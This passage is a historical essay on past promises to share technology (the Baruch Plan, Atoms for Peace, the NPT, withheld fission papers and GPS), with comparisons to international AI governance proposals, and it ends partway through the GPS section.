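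Sharing industrial know-how therefore depended on effective safeguards, but the leaders did not say who would decide when these were in place. In practice, the three governments that had made the promise would help decide. All three had seats on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly set up in January 1946. At Soviet insistence, the commission answered to the Security Council on security matters, where the United States and Britain, like the Soviet Union, had vetoes. A reluctant government could also quote the leaders' own warning that no safeguards would be a sufficient guarantee.

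Congress soon took control of the American part of the decision. Under the McMahon Act, officials could not exchange industrial information with any country until Congress declared by joint resolution that effective safeguards "have been established". In November, the leaders had asked only that someone devise them. An international agreement approved by Congress or the Senate would, however, override the act. Military advisers doubted that effective safeguards would be established. In a paper for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which the State Department later published, they put industrial information in the same category as bomb know-how and wrote that no realistic system of inspection was "as yet apparent".

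### An international owner for uranium

In January 1946, the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out what the United States should propose. Acheson's committee relied on a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos, taught the other members how atomic energy worked and drafted much of the plan.

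The consultants thought inspectors alone could not stop a country from cheating. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate every plant that could make material for bombs. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no single country would hold most of them if the scheme collapsed. Acheson and Conant saw the scheme mainly as a way to warn other governments early enough to act if a country started on a bomb.

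Countries could still run their own power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the authority would mix with another isotope to make it unusable in weapons. Groves and other critics called this impractical soon after the report came out in March, and they were right. The flaw was serious because the consultants relied on denaturing to separate what countries could safely have from what they could not.

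Under the November declaration the United States would have shared knowledge, and under the Acheson–Lilienthal scheme it would also have given up control, including control of its own plants. The difficulty was deciding when it would do so. The consultants at first wrote almost nothing about timing, except that the authority must begin with a survey of raw materials, and they feared that a schedule would imply distrust of the Soviet Union. Acheson's committee insisted on adding a schedule. Bush pointed out that American troops were going home while the Soviet Union kept large armies, so giving up the bomb in a single step would leave the Soviet Union stronger. Groves wanted the stages to show "where the American people would come out if someone suddenly doublecrossed them".

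The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) proposed that the United States release information in stages, starting with what other governments needed to judge whether the plan could work. Wu quotes the report's statement that this first release would contain "almost nothing of know-how". But know-how was a large part of what the Americans had. An extract in the Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* lists experience "obtainable only in the actual practice of making atomic weapons" among the assets in the American monopoly. The committee's covering letter left the date for ending bomb production to the American government.

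### Baruch's changes and the Soviet counter-proposal

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work. By the time he addressed the UN commission on 14 June 1946, he had added swift punishment for violators that no Security Council member could veto. He had also changed the plan so that private companies, licensed and inspected by the authority, would do much of the mining and refining.

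The dispute over the veto took up much time and was probably pointless. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace all saw that if a major power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. The United States had itself insisted on a veto when it helped write the UN Charter a year earlier.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed to begin with disarmament. A convention would ban the production and use of atomic weapons, and governments would destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. Committees would then study how to exchange scientific information and check compliance, and the veto would remain in place.

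Both governments said they wanted a world without atomic weapons, but they disagreed about who should give something up first. Negotiators never settled the full American timetable, so the order below is approximate.

| Plan | Step | United States gives up | Soviet Union gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | Talks | General information needed to judge the plan | Nothing in particular |
| American | Survey of raw materials | Little of military value | Secrecy about its uranium and its territory |
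| American | Authority takes over dangerous activities | Its plants and the know-how to run them | Its chance of building a bomb |
| American | Safeguards judged effective | Bomb production and existing bombs | Nothing further |
| Soviet | Convention takes effect | The right to make or use bombs | The same right, with no inspection yet |
| Soviet | Within three months | All its bombs | Nothing, since it has none |
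| Soviet | Later agreement on control | Whatever both sides accept | Whatever both sides accept |

Zaidi and Dafoe say that the order of steps in the American proposal contained a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States would learn about Soviet uranium early on and could then abandon the process having given up very little. They count the uranium survey among the features of Baruch's plan, though the consultants had already wanted one, and the three leaders had mentioned raw materials in November. Wallace made the same objection to Truman in the summer of 1946. He argued that the Soviet Union had two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its progress and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted to learn about both before deciding whether to continue.

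The commitment problem was worst at the last step, when the United States would have got everything it wanted from the exchange and would still have its bombs. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would give up its stockpile only once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb. If the Americans then found a reason to wait, other countries could have done little about it. Baruch's penalties would in principle have applied to the United States too, but it is hard to see who would have enforced them against the only country with atomic weapons.

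Gromyko's proposed sequence had the same fault, but it favored the Soviet Union. The Soviets would get everything they wanted after three months, before accepting any inspection, and their negotiators conceded that a second agreement on control might never follow.

In December 1945 the State Department had drawn up a plan with a less rigid sequence, in which one stage could begin before the previous one ended. Neither that plan nor a more even exchange of information played much part in the talks at the UN.

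### The vote and the growing stockpile

The commission's scientists reported in autumn 1946 that they saw no technical reason why control should be impossible. Most of their information came from the Smyth and Acheson–Lilienthal reports, and the Soviet member called the findings hypothetical because the data were "limited and incomplete". The complaint was self-serving, but the countries meant to benefit did have to judge the offer largely on what the United States had chosen to publish.

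On 31 December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that largely followed the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, its abstention effectively ended the plan, although the talks continued. In 1948 the commission admitted it had reached an impasse, and the General Assembly endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, but the endorsement was not binding. The UN suspended the work in November 1949, about three months after the first Soviet test.

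The United States kept making bombs throughout the talks. Zaidi and Dafoe put the stockpile at about 7 at the end of 1946, 13 a year later, 50 in 1948 and more than 100 in 1949. The American plan allowed production to continue, so this broke no promise. Bush and Groves had assumed as much in 1945, when they wrote to Byrnes about what to do with the bombs "in the meantime" (Bush and Groves, in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*). But each year of talks left the United States with more bombs to give up at the last step, and its reduced army depended more on them. Truman did not know the size of the stockpile in 1946, and he was visibly shocked at how small it was when Lilienthal told him in 1947.

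### Was the offer sincere?

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report seems to have been a sincere proposal. Its writers' reluctance to set a schedule would make little sense if they had only wanted to embarrass the Soviet Union. The politicians were less committed. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost any hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Baruch's team thought its plan was the most the United States could offer, and preferred no deal to a compromise. One historian they cite thinks Baruch designed the plan as a propaganda ploy.

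In July 1946 Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm against it. The letter could have come from a cynical president or from a sincere one who wanted working safeguards first. A better test of sincerity is whether the Americans ever offered to give up something valuable early on, to show good faith. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* finds that they never considered concessions on the overall proposal, although officials did disagree about the veto.

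The Soviet side was no more willing. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway used cables from Stalin's files to show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely. In October 1946, a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. The next month, Molotov asked to add permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed within two days.

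The Soviet position moved, at least on paper, but the change was limited. Soviet delegates later accepted only periodic inspections of declared plants and proposed almost nothing for finding secret ones. A Soviet diplomat had privately told one of Baruch's aides that October that his government wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside". Stalin had also ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, before the United States had made any offer.

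Holloway quotes Gromyko, who judged forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". Gromyko was an interested party, but his recollection matches what Stalin did at the time. It also suggests that Stalin refused partly because he did not believe the American promise, so Soviet intransigence does not entirely excuse the terms of the offer.

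Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the failure to several causes, and think the plan would have failed even without some of them. Inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack and threatened its closed regime. The two countries were also in conflict over Europe and Iran, and many American officials valued the monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have rescued the plan, and think it would have taken something as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945 or a much less ambitious Soviet Union. This is the most convincing reading, although historians know far more about the American side than the Soviet one. It is also compatible with some cynicism about the American offer, since a government that expected a refusal would have risked little by being generous.

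On the verdict scale, the promises to share industrial know-how and to give up the bombs never fell due, and the promise to keep releasing basic science was narrowed. The leaders had made the exchange of scientists conditional on reciprocity, which the Soviet Union did not offer, but they had attached no such condition to publication. A Manhattan Project committee found a large body of scientific fact that the government could safely release. Yet Bohr complained in 1950 that continued secrecy in atomic physics had split the world's scientists into separate camps.

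### Secrecy, and how far the case applies to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe blame secrecy for much of the poor American thinking about international control. Because so few people knew about the bomb, serious work on the subject began only after Hiroshima. Secrecy also gave power to those who controlled the information, above all Groves. He said that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb, but it tested one four years after Hiroshima. His estimate rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, so outsiders could not challenge it. Bush, Conant and other scientists expected a Soviet bomb much sooner, but secrecy rules kept them from making their case widely.

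That mistake probably made officials less willing to keep the promise. Sharing a monopoly that will last four years means giving up much less than sharing one that will last twenty, so officials who believed Groves overestimated what they would be giving away. News of Soviet spies in February 1946 then made the public more anxious to protect an "atomic secret" that scientists kept saying did not exist. Zaidi and Dafoe advise governments to consult a wide range of people before expanding secrecy, and to involve technical experts in the main decisions. They acknowledge that secrecy sometimes helps, because it lets leaders make conciliatory moves that voters would punish.

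They also warn against leaning too heavily on one case, and list several ways in which AI differs from atomic energy:

| | Atomic energy in the 1940s | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Governments | Mainly private companies |
| Secrecy | Heavily guarded, though the basic science was known | More public and international |
| Economic use | Uncertain and confined to a few places | Already widespread, with lower barriers to entry |
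| Danger | Easy to understand | Subtler and more dependent on theory |
| Accidents | Probably easier to manage | Harder, because the systems are complex and adaptive |
| Verification | Tests and supply chains fairly easy to monitor | Harder to monitor |
| Strategic value | Levels off once a country can survive an attack and strike back | No obvious limit |

The setting of the talks also differed from today's. They followed a catastrophic war and the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the powers involved had more sharply opposed interests, and knew less about each other, than today's great powers do.

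The contrast over secrecy has probably weakened since Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021, if Barkett is right that the most advanced systems are now opaque to almost everyone outside a few firms. Verification matters more than secrecy for promises to share. The Americans made sharing conditional on effective safeguards, and could say with some justification that nobody had produced any. An AI developer that promised to share its most capable systems "once it is safe" would set a condition even harder for outsiders to check. The developer might also have less reason to agree that the condition had been met, because a lead in AI may stay valuable, whereas a country with enough atomic bombs gains little from more of them.

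## Atoms for Peace and the promise of civilian nuclear technology

On 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers hand over some of their uranium to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and power stations. The United States went on to share a great deal of civilian nuclear technology, but mainly through its own deals with friendly governments. Very little uranium ever passed through the agency.

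Eisenhower made the offer in public, eight years after the first atomic test, so it is only a point of comparison for promises made in secret before a project succeeds. But American law still kept much of the technology secret in 1953, and governments later wrote a version of the offer into a treaty.

### Radioisotopes under the secrecy law

The United States had already begun to share one product of the bomb project: radioisotopes, which are radioactive forms of ordinary elements. Doctors use some to treat cancer, and biologists use others to trace substances through plants and animals. A wartime reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, could make them cheaply. The McMahon Act banned the export of material for bombs but was unclear about isotopes, and in September 1947 Truman announced that researchers abroad could have them.

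The historian Angela Creager tells the story of the isotope exports in *Life Atomic* (2013). Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed them from the start. In 1949 the dispute reached Congress over a shipment of radioactive iron to a Norwegian military laboratory. Oppenheimer told the hearing that isotopes were less important to a weapons programme than electronic devices but more important than vitamins. The exports continued after the hearing.

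The United States kept this promise, but doing so was easy. A shipment cost little and conveyed almost no know-how, and the customer had to order more when the isotope decayed. Recipients also had to report on their research, which was useful to the Americans.

### What Eisenhower offered

In *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) asked the governments "principally involved" to jointly contribute uranium and fissile material, which can sustain a chain reaction, to an international agency "to the extent permitted by elementary prudence". The agency would guard this stock and work out how to allocate it. One special purpose was to provide "abundant electrical energy in the power-starved areas of the world". Eisenhower admitted that the first contributions would be small, but said that governments could start without agreeing on worldwide inspection, an issue that had helped defeat the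 Baruch Plan.

Eisenhower mostly offered products, but he also offered some control, since an international body would decide who got the nuclear material. The offer had no deadline, and nobody could enforce it. He said only that he was prepared to submit a suitable plan to Congress.

Eisenhower also hoped to reduce the stockpiles available for bombs. David Fischer, a diplomat who helped negotiate the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and worked there until 1981, thought this was the main purpose. Fischer (1987), in *Looking back*, lists four tasks that Eisenhower had in mind: reduce American and Soviet stocks until neither side could launch a knockout blow, share out the material, check that recipients used it peacefully, and act as a clearing house for information. Eighty-one countries unanimously approved the agency's statute in October 1956. By the time the agency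 started work in Vienna a year later, Fischer writes, none of the four tasks looked likely to happen soon.

The first part of the offer was never carried out. According to declassified US government figures, the American arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960. Eisenhower had proposed joint contributions, and the two governments never agreed on any that would have reduced their arsenals, so the United States never became obliged to fulfill this part of the offer.

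### What the United States shared directly

Congress first had to loosen the McMahon Act. It did so with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which Eisenhower signed that August. The new law allowed the government to share civilian reactor technology and fuel with countries that signed an agreement for cooperation and guaranteed not to use the help for weapons. Congress had 30 days to review each agreement before it took effect. Turkey signed the first in June 1955, and dozens of other countries followed within a few years.

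In August 1955, more than 1,400 scientists from 73 countries met in Geneva for a UN conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, where the nuclear powers published a large amount of previously secret reactor data. Fischer's claim that by the end "almost all secrets of nuclear technology had been laid bare" is a little too strong, because the methods of enriching uranium (raising the share of the isotope that fuels reactors and bombs) stayed secret. At a second conference in 1958, the United States and Britain also published their research on fusion. The promise to share knowledge was therefore largely kept within five years of the speech.

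In June 1955, Eisenhower offered to pay half the cost of research reactors for friendly countries, and the government set a limit of $350,000 each. These small reactors produce isotopes and neutrons for experiments, not electricity. American research reactors went to Israel, Iran, Pakistan and South Africa, among others. Some recipients had little obvious use for one. South Vietnam got a reactor at Dalat, and in March 1975 an American team had to remove its fuel as the North Vietnamese army approached.

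### The uranium pool that nobody used

According to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), the United States pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235 to the IAEA and offered to match what others made available before July 1960. The Soviet Union pledged up to 50 kg and Britain 20 kg. With "some minute exceptions", none of this material ever reached Vienna. The agency never built a store or hired the guards that its statute provided for.

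One reason was low demand. Eisenhower had assumed that uranium would be scarce and nuclear power would soon be cheap, but by 1957 there was a glut of uranium, and competitive nuclear power was still years away. Countries that did want fuel found it quicker, and no more expensive, to deal directly with the supplier. Even when the agency arranged the sale of American power reactors to Mexico and Yugoslavia, Fischer calls its part a "legal fiction", probably adopted because neither government wanted to be seen buying from a superpower.

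The other reason was that Washington preferred to choose its own customers. If the IAEA had distributed the uranium, it would have had to respond to any member, whatever its politics or alliances. Under a bilateral agreement, the administration chose the recipient while Congress watched. American officials could also point out that the agency had no effective safeguards, the accounting and inspections meant to show that nobody has diverted material to weapons. The agency first applied safeguards in 1959, to three tons of Canadian uranium sold to Japan. By then, the United States had agreed to accept the safeguards of Euratom, the western European atomic energy community, in place of the IAEA's.

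The agency's first director general, Sterling Cole, was a former Republican congressman who had chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Cole complained that the bilateral deals were undercutting one of the agency's main functions and demanded that Washington change its policy, but Washington did not change it.

The pool might well have failed anyway, given the glut. Even so, the United States narrowed the promise when it kept the control Eisenhower had proposed to give to an international body, although friendly countries did get reactors and fuel.

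The IAEA did better with medicine and farming. In 1958, 13 member states offered 140 fellowships through it. The United States later gave $600,000 towards a laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, which sent out standard radioactive samples so that hospitals could calibrate their instruments. The agency went on to help poorer countries with many small projects using isotopes and radiation. Electricity for "power-starved areas" was much harder to deliver. Rauf (2015), a former IAEA official, counted only 30 countries with nuclear power more than sixty years after Eisenhower's speech, and few of them were poor. This was due more to cost and slow technical progress than to bad faith.

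### A fuel bank after sixty years

The idea of an international fuel store resurfaced repeatedly. Governments discussed shared fuel plants in the 1970s and 1980s without approving any, as Rauf and Simpson recount in *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. Interest revived after 2003, when inspectors were investigating Iran's enrichment programme. A guaranteed supply of fuel might persuade countries not to build their own enrichment plants, which can enrich uranium for bombs as well as reactors.

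In 2005 the United States offered a reserve of its own, enough to refuel a reactor about ten times. According to Arms Control Today, only countries that gave up enrichment and reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used fuel) would be eligible. A year later, the American ambassador to the IAEA told the same magazine that the material could not go into an international stockpile because American law required national control over it, which was close to the opposite of what Eisenhower had proposed.

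The first money for an international bank came from a private donor, the investor Warren Buffett. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, offered $50 million from him if the IAEA could raise another $100 million. The European Union, Kuwait, Norway, the United Arab Emirates and the United States had pledged that amount by May 2009. The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010, and Kazakhstan agreed to host it. The bank opened in August 2017 and received its first uranium in October 2019, almost 66 years after the speech.

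The bank is small. It holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fill one large reactor from empty or refuel it three times, while the commercial market supplies more than 380 refuellings a year. A country can draw on the bank only if its normal supply has failed, it cannot buy fuel elsewhere, it is in good standing on safeguards and it pays the full cost of replacing the fuel. Rauf considers these conditions stricter than any national export controls.

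Some supplier countries also wanted a veto over who could receive material they had sold to the bank. The IAEA secretariat objected and insisted on buying uranium without such conditions, because a guarantee of supply is worth little if a supplier can block it. The bank fulfilled this part of Eisenhower's offer late and in a much narrower form, as an emergency reserve.

### The treaty version

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, turned the offer into a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept safeguards. In return, Article IV recognises every member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", provided they comply with the treaty's ban on spreading weapons. All members also agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and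 technological information", taking into account the needs of developing countries.

Article V made a more specific promise about nuclear explosions, which some engineers in the 1960s hoped to use to dig canals and release natural gas. Because a device for digging a canal is also a bomb, members without nuclear weapons could not have their own. The treaty therefore promised them the benefits without discrimination, at a price "as low as possible" and with no charge for research and development.

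The benefits mostly failed to appear, so the obligation to share them arguably never arose. The United States set off 27 peaceful nuclear explosions between 1961 and 1973 and never found a commercial use for them. The Soviet Union set off more than 100 and had some success, for example in sealing runaway gas wells. No country without nuclear weapons ever received one. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all such explosions but has still not entered into force. In 2000 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to interpret Article V in light of that ban.

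Countries still dispute what Article IV requires. Since the mid-1970s, the main exporting countries have coordinated their controls through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which urges restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Iran and many developing countries argue that this breaches Article IV. They say they accepted inspections in exchange for access, and that the exporters then added conditions that are not in the treaty. Their argument became stronger in 2008, when the group exempted India from its main rule. India had never signed the treaty and had tested nuclear bombs, yet it could now buy reactors and fuel on terms that the group denied to other countries outside the treaty.

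The exporters reply that Article IV protects a right to peaceful use, subject to the ban on weapons, but does not oblige any particular country to sell a given machine. They also argue that controls make more exchange possible, because trade depends on confidence that buyers will not build bombs.

The wording favours exporters on individual sales, because "fullest possible" lets the seller judge what is possible. It favours them much less if they jointly refuse a whole category of technology to members with a clean record. The parties never agreed on what would count as a breach, and a refused buyer has no court it can readily turn to.

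### Why the United States delivered as much as it did

Historians have found several American motives besides generosity. Kenneth Osgood's *Total Cold War* (2006) treats Atoms for Peace largely as a propaganda campaign that drew attention to peaceful uses while the United States built up its nuclear arsenal. Eisenhower's adviser on psychological warfare, C. D. Jackson, wrote early drafts of the speech. John Krige argued in a 2006 article that scientific exchanges such as the Geneva conference also let the Americans find out how far other countries had got.

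The proposed pool would have helped the United States militarily. Two days after the speech, Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the country could give up two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still come out relatively stronger.

The United States also stood to profit from sharing reactor technology. American reactors ran on enriched uranium, and until the 1970s the United States was almost the only supplier outside the Soviet bloc, so a government that bought an American reactor then bought American fuel for years. Each agreement also tied a friendly country more closely to Washington.

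Self-interest explains the pattern of delivery well. Eisenhower told the UN that the American monopoly had ended several years earlier, and keeping reactor technology secret would have left the market to others. In terms of the simple model, the United States gave up little or nothing by keeping its promise, and may even have gained. The Americans kept enrichment secret because they still had a commercial monopoly on it and feared the spread of bombs. In 1960 they persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their own work on centrifuges, the machines that now do most of the world's enriching.

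It is harder to say how much the public promise added. The United States would probably have exported reactors without the speech, as Britain and Canada did. But the speech gave officials a reason to press Congress for the 1954 act, and an international agency probably would not have existed by 1957 without the speech.

### India's test and the cost of sharing

On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised both countries to use their help only for peaceful purposes, but neither had secured international inspections. India said that it had kept its word because this was a "peaceful nuclear explosion". That argument was more plausible in 1974 than it sounds now, because Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty assumed that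 nuclear explosions could have peaceful uses.

Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the United States responded by breaking a promise. Under a 1963 agreement, it was to fuel two American-built power reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay, for 30 years. In 1978, Congress barred nuclear exports to countries that did not put all their nuclear facilities under international safeguards, which India refused to do. American shipments stopped, and France took over the supply in 1982. India had given the United States good reason to reconsider, but as with Britain in 1946, a later statute overrode an existing agreement, and the beneficiary could do little about it.

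Political scientists disagree about whether India was typical. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation and found that countries that received civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build bombs, especially if they faced military threats. This held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists. Fuhrmann argues that civilian aid makes a bomb cheaper and gives leaders more confidence that they could build one.

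Matthew Kroenig, in *Importing the Bomb* (2009), blamed proliferation on a narrower kind of help: weapons designs, weapons-grade material, and plants for enrichment or reprocessing. Nicholas Miller went further in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), finding that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or get bombs. Miller accepted that such programmes add to technical ability, but argued that they also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and give a country more to lose from sanctions.

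The studies measure different things, so they conflict less than their titles suggest. A training agreement, for example, is very different from a working power station that depends on imported fuel. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign civilian agreements. Only about ten countries have built nuclear weapons, too few to settle the question statistically. It seems safe to say that civilian aid helped some weapons programmes, including India's, and that most recipients never tried to build a bomb.

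### Atoms for Peace as a model for AI

Several recent proposals would apply Eisenhower's bargain to AI. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) suggests that the United States and its allies regulate their own AI developers, share the benefits of safe systems with other countries, and work together to stop outsiders from undercutting the arrangement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an international agency and a non-proliferation agreement whose members would get access to advanced chips.

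Critics doubt that AI has anything like enriched uranium to trade. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved them into China despite export controls, and better algorithms can reduce the need for them. Hatz and a co-author, in *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, add that AI has no clear line between civilian and weapons-grade technology, and that restricting hardware could deepen the divide between rival blocs. They prefer "if-then commitments", under which development continues unless tests reveal a dangerous capability the parties named in advance.

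Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points to another difference, quoting two experts who find no nuclear equivalent to publicly releasing a capability that anyone can use and improve. The United States could send India fuel each year and later stop, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. So a developer that wants to keep its leverage will probably offer access through its own servers, or through chips it can stop supplying. A country that relied on such access would be in roughly India's position at Tarapur, with equipment that worked only as long as the supplier's government allowed deliveries.

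## Military research and systems opened to the public: the withheld fission papers and GPS

In 1940, American physicists agreed to withhold their papers on nuclear fission until it was safe to publish them, and the Physical Review printed many of them in 1946. In 1981, the US Defense Department said it would give civilians a signal from the Global Positioning System (GPS), its planned network of navigation satellites, and civilians still use that signal free of charge. The physicists and the department both made their promises before the technology fully worked, and both kept them. These cases only partly resemble secret projects, because GPS was a public programme with some classified details, and the physicists were largely promising one another.

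### Holding back papers without losing credit

Scientists usually get credit for a discovery by publishing it first, so a physicist who withholds a result may lose the credit to someone else. Szilard and a few other refugee physicists faced this problem in the spring of 1939, when they tried to stop publication on chain reactions. Under their plan, described in *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

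Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused to withhold its results. They doubted that everyone would honour a pact that only two refugees seemed to be promoting, and they feared losing both the credit and the money they needed for reactor research. An American press release had also wrongly stated that a Washington group had already observed the main result. In April 1939 the Paris team published an estimate of three or four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

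The idea revived in 1940, after war broke out in Europe. In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper, "Atomic Energy from U238". Turner pointed out that a reactor would turn uranium-238, the common form of uranium, into a new element that should itself be fissionable. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to ask the Physical Review to delay the paper. Enrico Fermi thought such secrecy absurd but withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so would work in a reactor. German scientists later got this measurement wrong and gave up on carbon.

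But on 15 June the Physical Review printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, of Berkeley, reporting the first step in the process that Turner had predicted. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, win support for a system of censorship.

Breit had proposed a committee that spring at the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body. Smyth describes how it worked in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official report of 1945. A Reference Committee covered every field of possible military interest, and Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium. An editor who was unsure about a paper sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it to the other members and told the editor what they had decided. The arrangement was entirely voluntary, and according to Weart the government took no part in it.

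In his letters to editors, Breit wrote that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, in a book or some other form. Each paper would carry its original date and an acknowledgement of its authors' public spirit. He gave no deadline, and nobody could have enforced the promise. Szilard thought credit might not be enough for young physicists who had not yet established a reputation, and had suggested a fund to supplement their salaries.

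### Publication in 1946

APS News found correspondence in which three physicists discussed whether to publish the withheld papers. On 5 March 1946, John Tate, editor of the Physical Review, told Edward Condon, president of the American Physical Society, that he was sending 18 withheld letters and articles for publication. He offered Condon the chance to stop him. Condon agreed that more delay would be pointless, but he was nervous about the "spy scare hysteria". He wanted Tate to check with Richard Tolman, who had led the Manhattan Project's committee on declassification.

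Tolman replied that a paper belonged to its author, and that neither the author nor the editor had a legal duty to consult anyone. He added that he would still seek advice, because something in the papers might fall under the Espionage Act. Tate had already consulted the authors, who were all in favour, but no surviving letter shows whether he took any more advice.

Many of the papers appeared in the April issue, including Turner's and two by Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley on element 94, plutonium. According to a note to the first of the two, *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (1946) by Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, the journal received the paper on 28 January 1941 and its authors voluntarily withheld it until the war ended. Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on elements heavier than uranium, so the delay evidently did not deprive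 them of credit.

This promise counts as kept, because the five-year wait was part of the agreement. But it was a weak test, because keeping the letters secret would have protected very little. Tate judged that the government's Smyth Report had already indicated everything in them.

### Where officials drew the line

The Smyth Report shows which knowledge the government was willing to release in August 1945. Henry Smyth, the Princeton physicist who wrote it, drew up the rules for its contents with Tolman. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, reproduces them. Each piece of information had to pass all three tests, and could pass each one in either of two ways:

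| Test | One way to pass | Another way to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | It matters to a reasonable understanding of the whole project | It is of real scientific interest and likely to help American scientists |
| Availability | Competent scientists generally know it already | They could work it out from what they know, plus the fact that the project succeeded |
| Military value | It has no real bearing on making bombs | Fifteen scientists in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover it within a year |

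The rules excluded anything about how to build the bomb, so they mainly allowed the release of what a capable rival could easily have found out. Three months later, the declaration of 15 November 1945 made a similar distinction between basic science and industrial methods.

Basic physics passed the tests more easily than chemistry or engineering did. Wellerstein (2017) says in *The Smyth Report* that this is one reason the report makes the bomb look like the work of physicists, although he thinks physicists' view of their own importance also played a part. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, written in 1962, Smyth gave two examples of major secrets he had left out: the type of barrier used to separate uranium at Oak Ridge, and the way xenon absorbs neutrons, which had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. Soviet readers spotted a reactor problem, probably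 the xenon effect, when a remark disappeared from the second edition, so the omission did not fully protect the secret.

Officials released more over the next two years. Quist counts about 500 documents declassified by the end of 1946, and in 1947 reviewers recommended releasing more than 1,000 of the roughly 1,200 they examined. Physicists could now publish what they had withheld in 1940 and 1941, but bomb design was still off limits, even for outsiders who worked it out for themselves. A group at the University of Pennsylvania who had not worked on the bomb held seminars on the physics behind the Smyth Report and turned their notes into a book. One member's son recalled in the Princeton Alumni Weekly that security concerns delayed the book from 1946 to 1948. Officials also persuaded the group to drop their discussion of implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by crushing the metal with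 explosives.

### Did Reagan open GPS to civilians?

GPS satellites broadcast the time and their orbits, and a receiver that picks up signals from four of them can calculate its position. According to many popular histories, President Ronald Reagan opened the system to civilians after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 on 1 September 1983. The airliner had strayed into Soviet airspace, and all 269 people on board died. On 16 September, the White House (1983) announced that the United States was "prepared to make" GPS "available to civilian aircraft" once the system became operational, which the White House expected to happen in 1988.

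But the Defense Department had planned a civilian signal ten years earlier. The Space Review's *The origin of civilian uses of GPS* quotes the April 1973 memo that set up the programme and told designers to consider civilian needs. It also quotes a 1974 management plan that provided for a signal "in the clear to both the military and civil user". Civilians were using GPS receivers before the airliner was shot down.

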